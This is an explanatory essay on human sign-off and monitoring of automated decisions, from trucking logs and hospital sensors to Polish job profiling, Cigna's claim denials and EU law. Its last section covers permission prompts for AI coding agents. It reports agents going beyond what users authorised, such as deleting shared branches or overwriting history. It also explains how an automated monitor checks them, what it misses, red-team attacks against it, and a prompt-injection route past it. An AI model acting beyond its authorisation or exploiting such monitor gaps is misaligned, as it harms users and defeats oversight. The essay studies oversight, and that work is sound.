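The law required a record of hours, but trucking companies used the devices for much wider surveillance, as Karen Levy describes in *Data Driven*, a book based on fieldwork. In the LPE Project's *Labor Under Many Eyes*, she compares the mandate to a law that requires everyone to carry a phone that makes calls. Because it is hard to buy a phone that only makes calls, the government would in effect have ordered everyone to get a smartphone, with its camera and location tracking. Trucking companies that had to buy ELDs could likewise get minute-by-minute tracking with them, and dispatchers could watch drivers from hundreds of miles away.

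In the Truckers News interview *New book considers the impact of electronic logging devices on drivers*, Levy says drivers took the devices as a sign that nobody trusted them to tell the truth. Many thought the real problems were low pay and detention time, the hours they spend waiting to load or unload. This fits the results on unsafe driving, because the devices made logs harder to falsify but did not address drivers' reasons for falsifying them.

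Some drivers benefited from ELDs. According to the Transportation Department's report, drivers said the devices had stopped dispatchers from pushing them to break the hours rules. A driver with a paper log could falsify it to drive another two hours if his boss insisted. Drivers paid by the mile also said that better records reduced mistakes in their pay. The department had estimated that each driver's ELD would save $809 a year in paperwork, against a cost of $419 for a device that sends its data over the cell network. The work-benefit disparity is therefore much smaller than it was for the printers or nurses, but these figures don't account for drivers losing some privacy.

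In the same way, more people could start reading the online retailer's log, such as a manager checking how long each supervisor took for lunch.

### Tampering with the devices

People can still falsify an automatic record. In November 2026, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration removed 133 devices from its list of registered electronic logging devices (ELDs), the most it had ever removed at once (Lockridge, *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List*, 2026). *Uncovering the ELD Software Security Gaps* (Wilkens, 2026) reports that dozens of registered devices may run on the same software, so a problem can persist after the regulator removes one of them. The American Trucking Associations want independent certification of the devices and closer oversight of their providers (Lockridge, *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification*, 2026).

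When logs were kept on paper, each driver had to falsify his own. A dishonest supplier of electronic logs can now falsify them for all its customers, and the false records look as if they came straight from the engine. The retailer has a similar problem if the company that sells it the agent also runs the log, since that company would have a reason and the means to hide the agent's mistakes.

It is hard to say how common tampering is. During a three-day campaign in May 2026, inspectors carried out 54,575 inspections, according to FleetOwner's *CVSA releases 2026 Roadcheck results highlighting vehicle and driver violations* (2026), and issued 146 orders taking drivers off the road for tampering, according to Heavy Duty Trucking (2026). That is about one order for every 370 inspections. But Overdrive's *ELD tampering in crosshairs for CVSA’s annual Roadcheck blitz* (2026) had published the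 dates and the focus on tampering in February, so drivers with false logs had three months to arrange not to work on those days.

Trucking companies that inspectors cited for tampering with electronic logging devices (ELDs) had an estimated crash rate 55.7% higher than other companies (Lockridge, 2026, *ELD Tampering Associated With Higher Crash Rates and Out of Service Rates*). The inspectors' alliance that did the study warns that this is only an association. Inspectors also took more of these companies' vehicles off the road, so the companies may be careless about safety in general.

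### Sensors on soap dispensers

Hospital staff are supposed to clean their hands whenever they move between patients, but they often do so less than half the time. In *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*, Staats, Dai and colleagues studied an automatic system that used radio tags to record which caregivers used soap and sanitizer dispensers in 71 hospital units over three and a half years. The study covered more than 5,200 caregivers at 42 hospitals, according to WashU's *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance*.

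Hand-washing compliance rose sharply when the hospitals began to monitor individuals, kept rising for a while and then gradually declined. KevinMD's *Solving health care's hand washing puzzle* (2018) reports that after three years compliance was back to its level in the first month of monitoring. The researchers calculated that it would take ten years to fall to its level before monitoring. That projection goes far beyond their data, but the monitoring was evidently still helping after three years.

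Hospital units that already had better habits gained more from monitoring than units with worse ones, so a hospital that buys sensors to improve its worst wards may be disappointed. The researchers concluded that managers cannot "monitor and forget". A plausible reason is that sensors only record low scores, and staff soon notice whether anyone responds to them.

Some units stopped monitoring individuals but kept counting how often people used the dispensers. Hand-washing in these units then fell below its level before monitoring began. Monitoring may have weakened the staff's motivation to wash their hands for the patients' sake, leaving them with less reason to do it once the sensors no longer identified them. But the hospitals presumably chose which units would stop, and may have chosen ones where managers had lost interest in hand-washing. A hospital could distinguish between these explanations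 by choosing at random which units stop monitoring individuals.

The study measured hand-washing, not infections. This gap between the rule and its purpose is probably less serious than in trucking, because clean hands do prevent infections and a nurse has no obvious reason to do something dangerous to make up for washing more. But washing more takes time from other work, and the dispenser count doesn't show which work, or whether each use was a thorough wash or a quick squirt.

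### Factory lines behind a curtain

People sometimes hide conduct that would help their employer. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) studied a mobile phone factory in southern China. Managers could see across the factory floors, hat colors showed everyone's role, and computers tracked output in real time. Bernstein placed three Chinese-born students on the assembly lines as ordinary workers for a month. Only three senior managers at the site knew who they were.

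Colleagues taught the students faster ways to do their jobs, and told them to go back to the official way whenever a manager or customer came near. One job was to attach covers with bar-code stickers to circuit boards and scan the codes. Workers were supposed to apply the stickers one at a time, and later take each board out again to scan it. Instead, they scanned all the stickers while they were still on the roll, which a student estimated made applying them at least four times as fast.

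Workers also put two people at stations meant for one, and sent the extra people to a rest area when someone important visited. The print shops' software had the same rule of one operator per process, which was just as unrealistic.

The factory paid a flat rate per shift, so the workers didn't earn more by working faster. They said they needed their tricks to meet the targets, but they left the suggestion boxes empty. Explaining a trick to management took too much effort, they said, because managers would ask for data the workers didn't have. If something went wrong, an observer would blame the departure from the official process, even when it was an attempt to fix the problem.

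The factory also had two records of output that didn't match. According to one student, the man who filled in her line's whiteboard always wrote 240 units an hour, the target, without looking at the computer's count. The line reached its total by the end of the day, but he invented the hourly figures to keep managers from coming over to complain.

Bernstein had planned an experiment with more visibility, but he changed it after a worker remarked that they could be much more productive with curtains all around the line. He randomly chose two of 16 lines and surrounded them with curtains for five months. Each line had a day shift and a night shift, so he could compare four curtained shifts with 28 others that made nearly the same product. The curtained shifts went from an average of 216 defect-free units an hour to 240, while the others went from 219 to 218.

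The curtained shifts therefore gained about 25 units an hour relative to the others, or roughly 11%. When Bernstein allowed for lasting differences between individual lines, the estimate fell to between 14 and 17 units, or about 7 to 8%. A more cautious test using only before-and-after averages gave 21 units, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 40. Output very probably rose, but four curtained shifts are too few to say precisely by how much.

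A Hawthorne effect is unlikely to explain the improvement. The night shift believed the curtains were for something the day shift was doing, yet workers who started on nights improved at least as much as those who started on days.

Workers attributed about a third of the gain to fewer interruptions and to no longer having to put on a show for visitors. They attributed the rest to fixing small problems immediately and trying out new methods. The students counted 16 new ideas in the first week. On one line, workers copied down English error messages that they couldn't read. Their line supporter, a junior supervisor, got an engineering manager to translate the messages and posted the translations next to the computer. After that, workers could solve some problems themselves instead of waiting for an engineer.

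The curtain hid how people worked, but managers and customers could still follow output and quality through the computer system. The workers asked for a large monitor inside the curtain showing the true count, while they kept writing smooth hourly figures on the whiteboard outside. They wanted an accurate automatic record when it helped them do the job. After about a month, analysts noticed the higher output, and many people went inside to see what was different.

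The study covered a single factory, and Bernstein couldn't take the curtains down to see whether output would fall, because the busy season had begun. Workers on a curtained line could still see each other, so the results don't show what would happen if each person had complete privacy. He counted units that passed the factory's checks, which would miss injuries and faults that appeared months later. Some workers cut the fingertips off their protective gloves to work faster. One said that many tasks didn't need gloves and that management required them for show, but we can't tell from the output figures whether this was true.

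### Recording conduct or results

The phone factory could leave its workers alone because it counted good units every hour, so a bad idea tried behind the curtain would quickly have lowered the count. A trucking regulator can't rely on crash counts in this way, because crashes are so rare that a dangerous driver may go years without one. It has to record something that happens every day, such as hours at the wheel. Compliance with the hours rules then improved greatly, but the crashes that the rules were meant to prevent did not clearly become rarer.

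Automatic recording largely ensures that entries get made, and it makes casual lying difficult, but the recorded rule can still be a poor measure of what the organization wants. Suppose the retailer requires supervisors to keep each refund request open for at least thirty seconds. The software can measure this precisely, but compliance will soon be close to 100% because a supervisor can open a request and answer her email, much as staff can inflate a count of how often they use AI. The retailer would learn more by having someone recheck a random sample of refunds each week and count those approved wrongly.

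Checking a sample afterwards works for refunds because they are frequent and a bad one costs little. If the agent could also delete the customer database, a later check would be too late, and the retailer would have to control the deletion itself. It should then consider how the control burdens the people who have to follow it. A driver who loses $72 at a slow warehouse will look for another way to earn it, and a supervisor who has to clear forty requests by five o'clock will cut corners to finish.

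## Officials and doctors who sign off on automated decisions

In many offices, a person has to confirm what a program has decided about somebody else, such as a job seeker or a patient. This approval gate leaves a human in charge in principle. But the reviewer has to do extra work to catch a wrong decision, which mostly hurts someone outside the office.

### Poland's three profiles

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centers used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, called profiles. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2018), in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, describe how it worked. The program took eight facts about a person, such as age and education, from the job center's records. A counselor interviewed the person and picked preset answers to 16 more questions. The program scored the answers and used the scores to assign a profile. People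 in profile II could apply for the widest range of help. Those in profile III, about a third of the total, could get almost none, and nobody could appeal.

Counselors could change the profile but rarely did. According to the labor ministry, counselors had changed only 0.58% of all profiles, though 49.3% of counselors had changed at least one. At that rate, a counselor who profiled 234 people, the average caseload in 2014, would have changed one or two. A later figure was higher, but still below 4%.

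Counselors could accept the program's answer without explanation, but to change it they had to type a justification, which took time and which the ministry could inspect. They also saw a green warning on the screen that the system recorded every change. Interviews were rushed, averaging 5.2 minutes in December 2014, or about 20 seconds for each question the counselor had to answer. In 2015 most interviews took four minutes or less.

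Counselors seem to have been reluctant to overrule the program more because disagreeing brought trouble and exposure than because they believed the computer was objective. Officials promoted it as objective, contrasting its numbers with the "subjective" judgments of staff. But GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) cites an official evaluation in which 44% of staff called the program useless for their everyday work. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that counselors were reluctant to overrule the program even though they were critical of it.

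It is also unclear how far the ministry meant the option to help unemployed people. In its training materials, it told counselors they could change a profile if someone's attitude didn't match their answers, and advised them to hide the list of possible answers in case people lied to get more help.

### Changing the answers instead

The 0.58% leaves out most of the counselors' influence, because they also chose which answers to tick. One question, about why the person had difficulty finding work, had 22 possible answers, none of which covered homelessness or a criminal record. One counselor ticked "too much competition" for homeless people if she thought their only problem was the lack of an address, and poor job-seeking skills if the problem was hygiene. Some job seekers gave conditional answers. Someone might be willing to commute three hours a day for a good enough wage, and the counselor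 had to decide on the spot whether that counted as being ready to commute.

The unemployed person couldn't see what the counselor had ticked, so he couldn't correct it. According to GISWatch, some staff adjusted a profile to meet the person's expectations. As with the hospital scanners, the log recorded open disagreement, but a quiet workaround looked like normal use. The ministry analyzed the reasons counselors gave for changing profiles, but this couldn't reveal which answers they had altered to meet those expectations.

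The counselors' power to overrule individual results also did little to fix the program's general faults. The system ended because outside campaigners persuaded Poland's human rights commissioner to take the case to the Constitutional Court, which ruled in 2018 that the law behind the profiling was unconstitutional. The government stopped using the program a year later.

### What a low rate of disagreement can mean

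At a rate of 0.58%, reviewers change about six of every 1,000 decisions the program makes. As with a high approval rate at the online retailer, this could be because the program was almost always right or because nobody was checking.

| Wrong decisions by the program | Wrong decisions the reviewer corrected | Catch rate | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 100% | 0 |
| 100 | 6 | 6% | 94 |
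| 100 | 0 (she changed six correct ones) | 0% | 106 |

The rate of disagreement is 0.6% in every row. Neither this rate nor a higher one would show whether review improves decisions, since a reviewer who changes 200 decisions may be correcting errors or introducing them.

To find the catch rate, someone has to know the right answers. An experienced colleague could decide a random sample of cases afresh without seeing the program's result, or the organization could plant known errors among the real cases. Either method would have been difficult in Poland, because it wasn't clear what a correct profile was. An internal ministry report from 2013 shows that officials wanted about 60% of people in profile II and 20% in each of the others, and adjusted the formula to produce that split. A colleague could have judged what help a person needed, but the program was not built to measure that.

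### Cigna's doctors

Some plans from Cigna, an American health insurer, state that a medical director, who is a doctor, will decide whether a treatment was medically necessary. Cigna also uses software called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", to identify claims it can deny. In 2023 the news organization ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors were signing off on these denials in batches, without opening the patients' files. According to ProPublica's figures, repeated in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025), the doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

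That is about 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes per claim, they would have needed 25,000 hours, or roughly 75 doctors working full time for the two months. Paying doctors to decide every claim individually is expensive, and if the reports are right, Cigna avoided that expense by having them sign off on claims in batches without deciding each one.

Cigna called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory". The company said PxDx is a simple way to speed up payment for common, fairly cheap tests and treatments, and is "not powered by AI or an algorithm". It said other insurers and the government's Medicare agency have used similar reviews for years. It also said the review takes place after treatment, so it doesn't deny anyone care, and that most patients pay nothing extra even when Cigna denies the claim.

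When only the procedure and the diagnosis matter, a doctor could reasonably use her medical judgment once, when she approves the list of diagnoses that the software compares with each procedure. Looking at each claim might then add nothing. This approach fails when a patient had an unusual reason for the test, because the reason is in the file and nobody opens it.

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) says that state law requires "thorough, fair, and objective" reviews of claims, and that the case raises the question of whether an algorithm can meet that standard. On March 31, 2025, Judge Dale Drozd granted part of Cigna's motion to dismiss. He threw out the claims for denied benefits but allowed the patients to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead*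 (2025). Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that he let the claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to act in the patients' interest) go forward.

Cigna had argued that PxDx satisfies the plan because its doctors control it. Drozd replied that the plan's plain language doesn't allow an algorithm to make the decision just because "a medical director pushes the button". He was ruling on the patients' allegations and the plan's wording, and no court has yet established how the doctors actually worked.

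He also found that three of the six patients had no standing to sue over PxDx, because a Cigna medical officer stated that the software had not handled their claims and they had no evidence that it had. Other insurers have made similar statements, and Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* notes that patients find them hard to disprove. A log of which claims the software picked out and how long a doctor had each file open could settle such disputes, but the insurer would hold it.

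The case is set for trial on November 30, 2027. In *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, the two sides report that Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Two of the six patients remain as plaintiffs. The filing proposed giving them until October 29, 2026 to ask the court to let them represent other patients, and making the last brief on that request due in March 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

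### Automation bias

Even a reviewer with plenty of time may agree too readily. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a program's output. It can lead to errors of omission, where a person overlooks a problem because the program didn't flag it, and errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong recommendation. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) cites studies in which people often accepted incorrect AI recommendations, and in which explanations from the system didn't reliably fix this. It also suggests that trust can grow with every satisfactory use, and that serious failures may be too rare to correct it.

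In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green compared 41 such policies with research on how people perform when they work with algorithms. He argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. The policies can then do harm by making a faulty algorithm look safe and allowing agencies and vendors to avoid responsibility for it. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval for both before they start.

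The Polish case fits his conclusion but suggests a different cause. Counselors who criticized the program but kept its answer probably weren't showing automation bias. *How Context Matters*, a 2025 study of the same program, argues that researchers had concentrated on people's mental limits and neglected their circumstances. It identifies four kinds of influence on whether staff really oversee a program: the policy, the organization, the staff's professionalism and the technology.

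Oversight can also work. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarizes a study of a risk score for screening child welfare cases. Results were better when staff could consider other information and overrule the score. According to the summary, this is more feasible when staff have training and experience in making the decisions without a program. That experience may become scarcer because new staff in an automated office may never decide a case on their own.

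### What European law asks of reviewers

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and seriously affect someone. An organization might try to get around this by having an employee click "confirm". *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes official guidelines that rule this out by requiring oversight to be more than "a token gesture". It acknowledges that nobody has fully defined what makes human intervention meaningful.

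Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is more specific. It covers high-risk AI systems, which include many of those that affect people's jobs or public benefits. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe its purpose as reducing the risks that technical safeguards can't eliminate. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate, the people assigned to do this must be able to:

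- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when something goes wrong
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system or stop it

With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match from a system that identifies people remotely, such as by their faces, before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

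The act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and public benefits. A company should therefore check the act's current text for the date that applies to it.

Article 14 mainly binds whoever builds the system. A provider could comply by supplying a clear screen and a working override button, even if the employer then gave the reviewer four minutes per case. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, criticizes both laws for specifying too little about the quality of oversight and the place of overseers in an organization's governance. The Polish program might have fallen outside the AI Act altogether, because the act isn't meant to cover simple software that only follows rules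 written by people.

### What a reviewer needs

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) starts from four requirements that other researchers had proposed for an effective overseer: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognize a problem, control over one's own conduct (not being exhausted, for example) and the motivation to do the job properly.

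They then asked 12 experts in psychology and computer science to check how an AI system had graded students' answers. The experts had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each, which is close to what a Polish counselor had for each question. Many tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the kinds of mistakes the system tended to make, or concentrating on borderline grades. They also wanted a clear role, some understanding of how the system graded, a meaningful way to contribute, and contact with other reviewers. The researchers studied how the experts experienced the task, so the workshops don't show which approach catches the most errors.

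Kasneci and Kasneci warn that when reviewers lack time, evidence or authority, human review exists in name only. They recommend that reviewers justify important decisions in their own words. In Poland, counselors had to justify only disagreement, so requiring a justification either way would have removed some of the incentive to agree. But a counselor with four minutes would probably have pasted in the same sentence every time, so the requirement is worth adding only if reviewers get time to write.

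People responsible for preventing harm need the authority to do so. Gaube and colleagues warn that without it there is only an illusion of control, as with the Ontario nurses who had to vouch for surgeons. The researchers also recommend that someone monitor results over days or weeks and be able to change the system itself. A Polish counselor, for example, could correct one homeless person's profile but couldn't add homelessness to the list of answers.

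Most lists of what reviewers need include training. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) recommends it together with support, explainable decisions and a clear interface. A single course is unlikely to be enough. The research project AUTO-WELF (2025) found that caseworkers regularly have to adapt their work to new automated systems.

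Reviewers also need protection when they disagree with the system. The Polish system drew the ministry's attention to every change a counselor made, so wrongly changing a decision was riskier for her than wrongly accepting one. The online retailer could easily create the same problem. Suppose its agent refuses refunds and a supervisor has to confirm each refusal. If her manager questions only the refusals she overturns, she will soon learn to confirm them all. The manager could avoid this by checking a random sample of her confirmations just as closely.

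### The case for keeping the signature

Sign-off makes someone answerable for a decision, which is useful even when reviewers catch few errors. Cigna's patients have a case partly because their plan promised that a medical director would decide. If the plan had said that software would decide, their case would be much weaker, however careless the denials were. But it is fair to hold the doctor herself responsible only if she had a real chance to decide; otherwise, her signature mainly gives the company someone to blame.

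When an official is named, the affected person also knows whom to ask for reasons, which makes it easier to appeal. But the Polish system showed that sign-off doesn't guarantee an appeal. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, studied statistics from 100 job centers, interviewed officials and unemployed people, and recommended that people be able to appeal their profile. Reviewing appeals could also be a better use of an official's time than confirming every case, because someone who knows the facts believes those decisions are wrong. But people can appeal only if they know a decision was made. One unemployed person whom Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska interviewed didn't know which profile the job center had assigned, or even that there were three.

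Finally, someone has to deal with cases that a program's designers didn't foresee. A counselor who met a homeless man could have seen that none of the 22 answers described him, and used her power to change his profile to get him more help. But staff at one Polish job center made sure that homeless people ended up in profile III whatever the program had computed, which shut them out of most of the help available.

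## Permission prompts for AI coding agents

Polish counselors had a few minutes to decide whether a program was right about someone. Programmers who use AI coding agents may have to approve dozens or hundreds of requests a day, usually in the middle of other work.

A coding agent takes an instruction in ordinary language and carries it out by editing files and running commands. Suppose an engineer at the online retailer types "refund emails show the wrong currency, please fix". The agent searches the code, changes two files and runs the tests. The tests need a package (a bundle of other people's code) that isn't installed, so the agent downloads it and runs them again. Some steps can do damage that never shows up in the finished code. A single command can delete a folder, send a password to an outside website or change the live customer database.

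Many agents therefore stop before such a step and ask for permission. The engineer sees the command and can allow it, refuse it, or tell the agent to stop asking about commands of that kind. Each prompt interrupts her, but if she stops a disaster, much of the benefit goes to her employer and its customers.

### Approval rates in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. At some point, 62% of users had turned off the prompts entirely or for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

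About half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed more than they appeared to. A rule that allows any Python program in practice allows anything, because the agent can write a program to do it, such as one that deletes files. An engineer with such a rule may still get prompts for minor commands while the most powerful ones run without a prompt.

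Anthropic suspects that many users approve requests by reflex, but a 97% approval rate doesn't prove it, just as the Polish counselors' low rate of disagreement didn't prove that they weren't checking. If 1% of requests were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of all requests, which is higher than the actual 97%.

### One dangerous command in each session

To measure how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with those of auto mode, its automated check, on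 the same commands.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. The automated check stopped 937, or 89%.

| | Check stopped it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person allowed it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Blocking every command that either the person or the check stopped would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%, six more than the check alone. People stopped about 15% of the commands that the check also stopped, but only 5% of those it missed. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the commands the check missed were also harder for people to recognize. A company therefore can't assume that a tired reviewer will catch what the check misses.

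Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's catch rate stayed flat. This looks like the alert fatigue that hospitals worry about with their scanners. Some of the drop might have another cause. The testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the timing. Fatigue explains only a small part of the poor result, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even at the start.

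The experiment has important limits. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it benefits when people leave its agents running longer. The testers had no stake in the code, so they lost nothing by approving a bad command. An engineer might look harder at a command that could wipe her own team's database. On the other hand, being observed may have made the testers more careful than usual (the Hawthorne effect).

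Each tester saw only one planted command, so we can't tell whether everyone catches about one in seven, or a few people catch nearly all of them and the rest catch none. In the second case, a company could choose those few people as its reviewers. The experiment also didn't measure false alarms, so a program that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

The 13.6% catch rate also doesn't hold for human review in general. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found a much higher rate among people who didn't work in software. In one group, 34 people approved or refused each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant that handled their email and a trip. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions. People blocked 59.6% of these and still approved 94.1% of the actions the tasks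 required.

Participants in both experiments had nothing of their own at risk, so a lack of stakes can't explain the difference. Yan's participants saw only 18 requests, each in plain language, and more than a third were out of bounds. Any of these factors could have helped, and the two studies can't separate their effects. Also, 30 of the 34 out-of-bounds requests that Yan's participants approved were to phone the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but few people would mind it, so approving it was hardly a mistake.

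### How the automated check works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains which actions the system checks. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run without a check. So do edits inside the project folder, because programmers can review and undo them later. A second AI model checks most other actions, including shell commands and web requests.

This model first gives a quick yes or no, and Anthropic tuned it to block when in doubt. If the answer is to block, the model reconsiders the action at greater length, which removes most of the false alarms. It receives the user's messages and the commands the agent wants to run, but not the agent's explanations, so those can't sway its decision. It also doesn't receive the files and web pages the agent has read, which might contain instructions from an attacker.

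The model applies more than twenty rules against actions such as destroying data, sending it outside the company or switching off logs. It also checks whether the user authorized the action. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" doesn't authorize the agent to delete branches (separate versions of the code) from a shared server, since the user may have meant only the copies on her own computer. When the model blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task.

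When Anthropic tested an earlier version on 10,000 real actions from its staff's sessions, that version blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

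The check's miss rate, like the human one, depends on the test. In another test, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks designing attacks to get past the check. After Anthropic made changes in response, the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

With an 89% catch rate and a 0.4% false alarm rate, the check would stop roughly nine of the 10 dangerous requests in the earlier example and about four of the 990 harmless ones. It would approve almost 99% of all requests, compared with 97% for people, while catching far more of the dangerous ones than people do.

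### What still goes to a person

Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission after the check has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The agent may also ask after a single block. The check never approves certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, so a user who wants to do one of these has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its plans for individuals and small teams in August 2026, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on.

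Some of its customers similarly keep human review for actions that are hard to undo or that communicate with other people on their behalf. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's website, describes engineers at three companies who use auto mode for most of their work. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, goes back to checking each action by hand when the agent is working on production systems. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, reads the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers, so their satisfaction is weak evidence, but their exceptions are sensible.

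Kunsman's habit makes another of Anthropic's findings harder to interpret. The company examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But if many people switch to manual approval for their most dangerous work, manual sessions will contain serious accidents more often even if manual review is no worse at preventing them. Flagged sessions also aren't a random sample, and an AI model graded the harm.

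People asked to review an AI agent's actions often approve ones that go too far. In a second group in Yan's experiment, an AI model approved eight of the 18 actions and left the other 10 to the participants. Those 10 included all seven actions that went too far, and participants approved those seven 46% of the time. A third group wrote standing rules in advance for categories such as spending money or deleting things, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the assistant then asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went too far. This group blocked the least of the three, possibly because people who had written rules felt they had already taken care of the problem, though Yan didn't test that explanation.

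### The commands that get through

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions all day. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he points out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment.

How much this matters depends on how much work the agents do. If a company's agents attempted 100 dangerous commands a year, then at the rates in the experiment, people would let through about 86 and the check about 11. But companies adopt auto mode so that agents can do more with less supervision. If the agents attempted eight times as many dangerous commands as a result, the check would let through about as many as people did before.

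Willison worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 such attacks, ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models running in auto mode. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the check itself works, because the check had very little to stop. Even with no permission checks, an average of only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models.

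Willison wants more independent confirmation, and he gives an example that he thinks no version of auto mode could handle. A package's instructions include a command for the agent to fetch some files before it runs the tests. The command looks like routine setup, but it runs a second package that steals data. An engineer who read the prompt carefully would probably approve it too.

He would rather run agents where they can't reach any data or tools that could do harm. Programmers can do this with a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that Claude Code shows 84% fewer prompts when commands inside a sandbox can run without approval. A sandbox limits the damage from a command that everyone has misjudged, but only if someone has configured it correctly. Anthropic considers sandboxes safe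 but laborious, because each new capability needs its own setup and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

### Why developers read plans and skip commands

Users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of commands, perhaps partly because a larger share of the plans deserved it. An agent can easily misunderstand what someone wants, while most commands are routine. The 39% also doesn't measure how often users catch bad plans. A user might reject a plan over its color scheme without noticing that it deletes the backups, and nobody has reported testing users by planting a bad plan among good ones.

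But people do seem to read plans more carefully, partly because they can understand them. A plan describes the work in ordinary language, whereas a prompt usually shows a single line of code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, found that uninformative prompts played a part in 31 of them. A prompt to run a setup script, for example, shows the script's name but not what the script will do. In 80 reports, the users had turned on automatic approval. The study covers only cases where something went wrong, so it can't show how often either problem leads to damage.

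Reading a plan also benefits the programmer directly, because correcting a mistake in it saves her from getting the wrong program. When she reads a command, the benefit is that an accident doesn't happen. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about when they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

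Refusing a command may also achieve less than rejecting a plan, which rules out the whole approach. After a refusal, the agent can try another command to the same end. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they handle permission requests. They recommend that tools let people specify whether they are refusing only the command or the whole approach. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the person may just be tired. Any program that offers to stop asking after several approvals risks this mistake.

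Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't necessarily review its actions as carefully. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could be due to chance.

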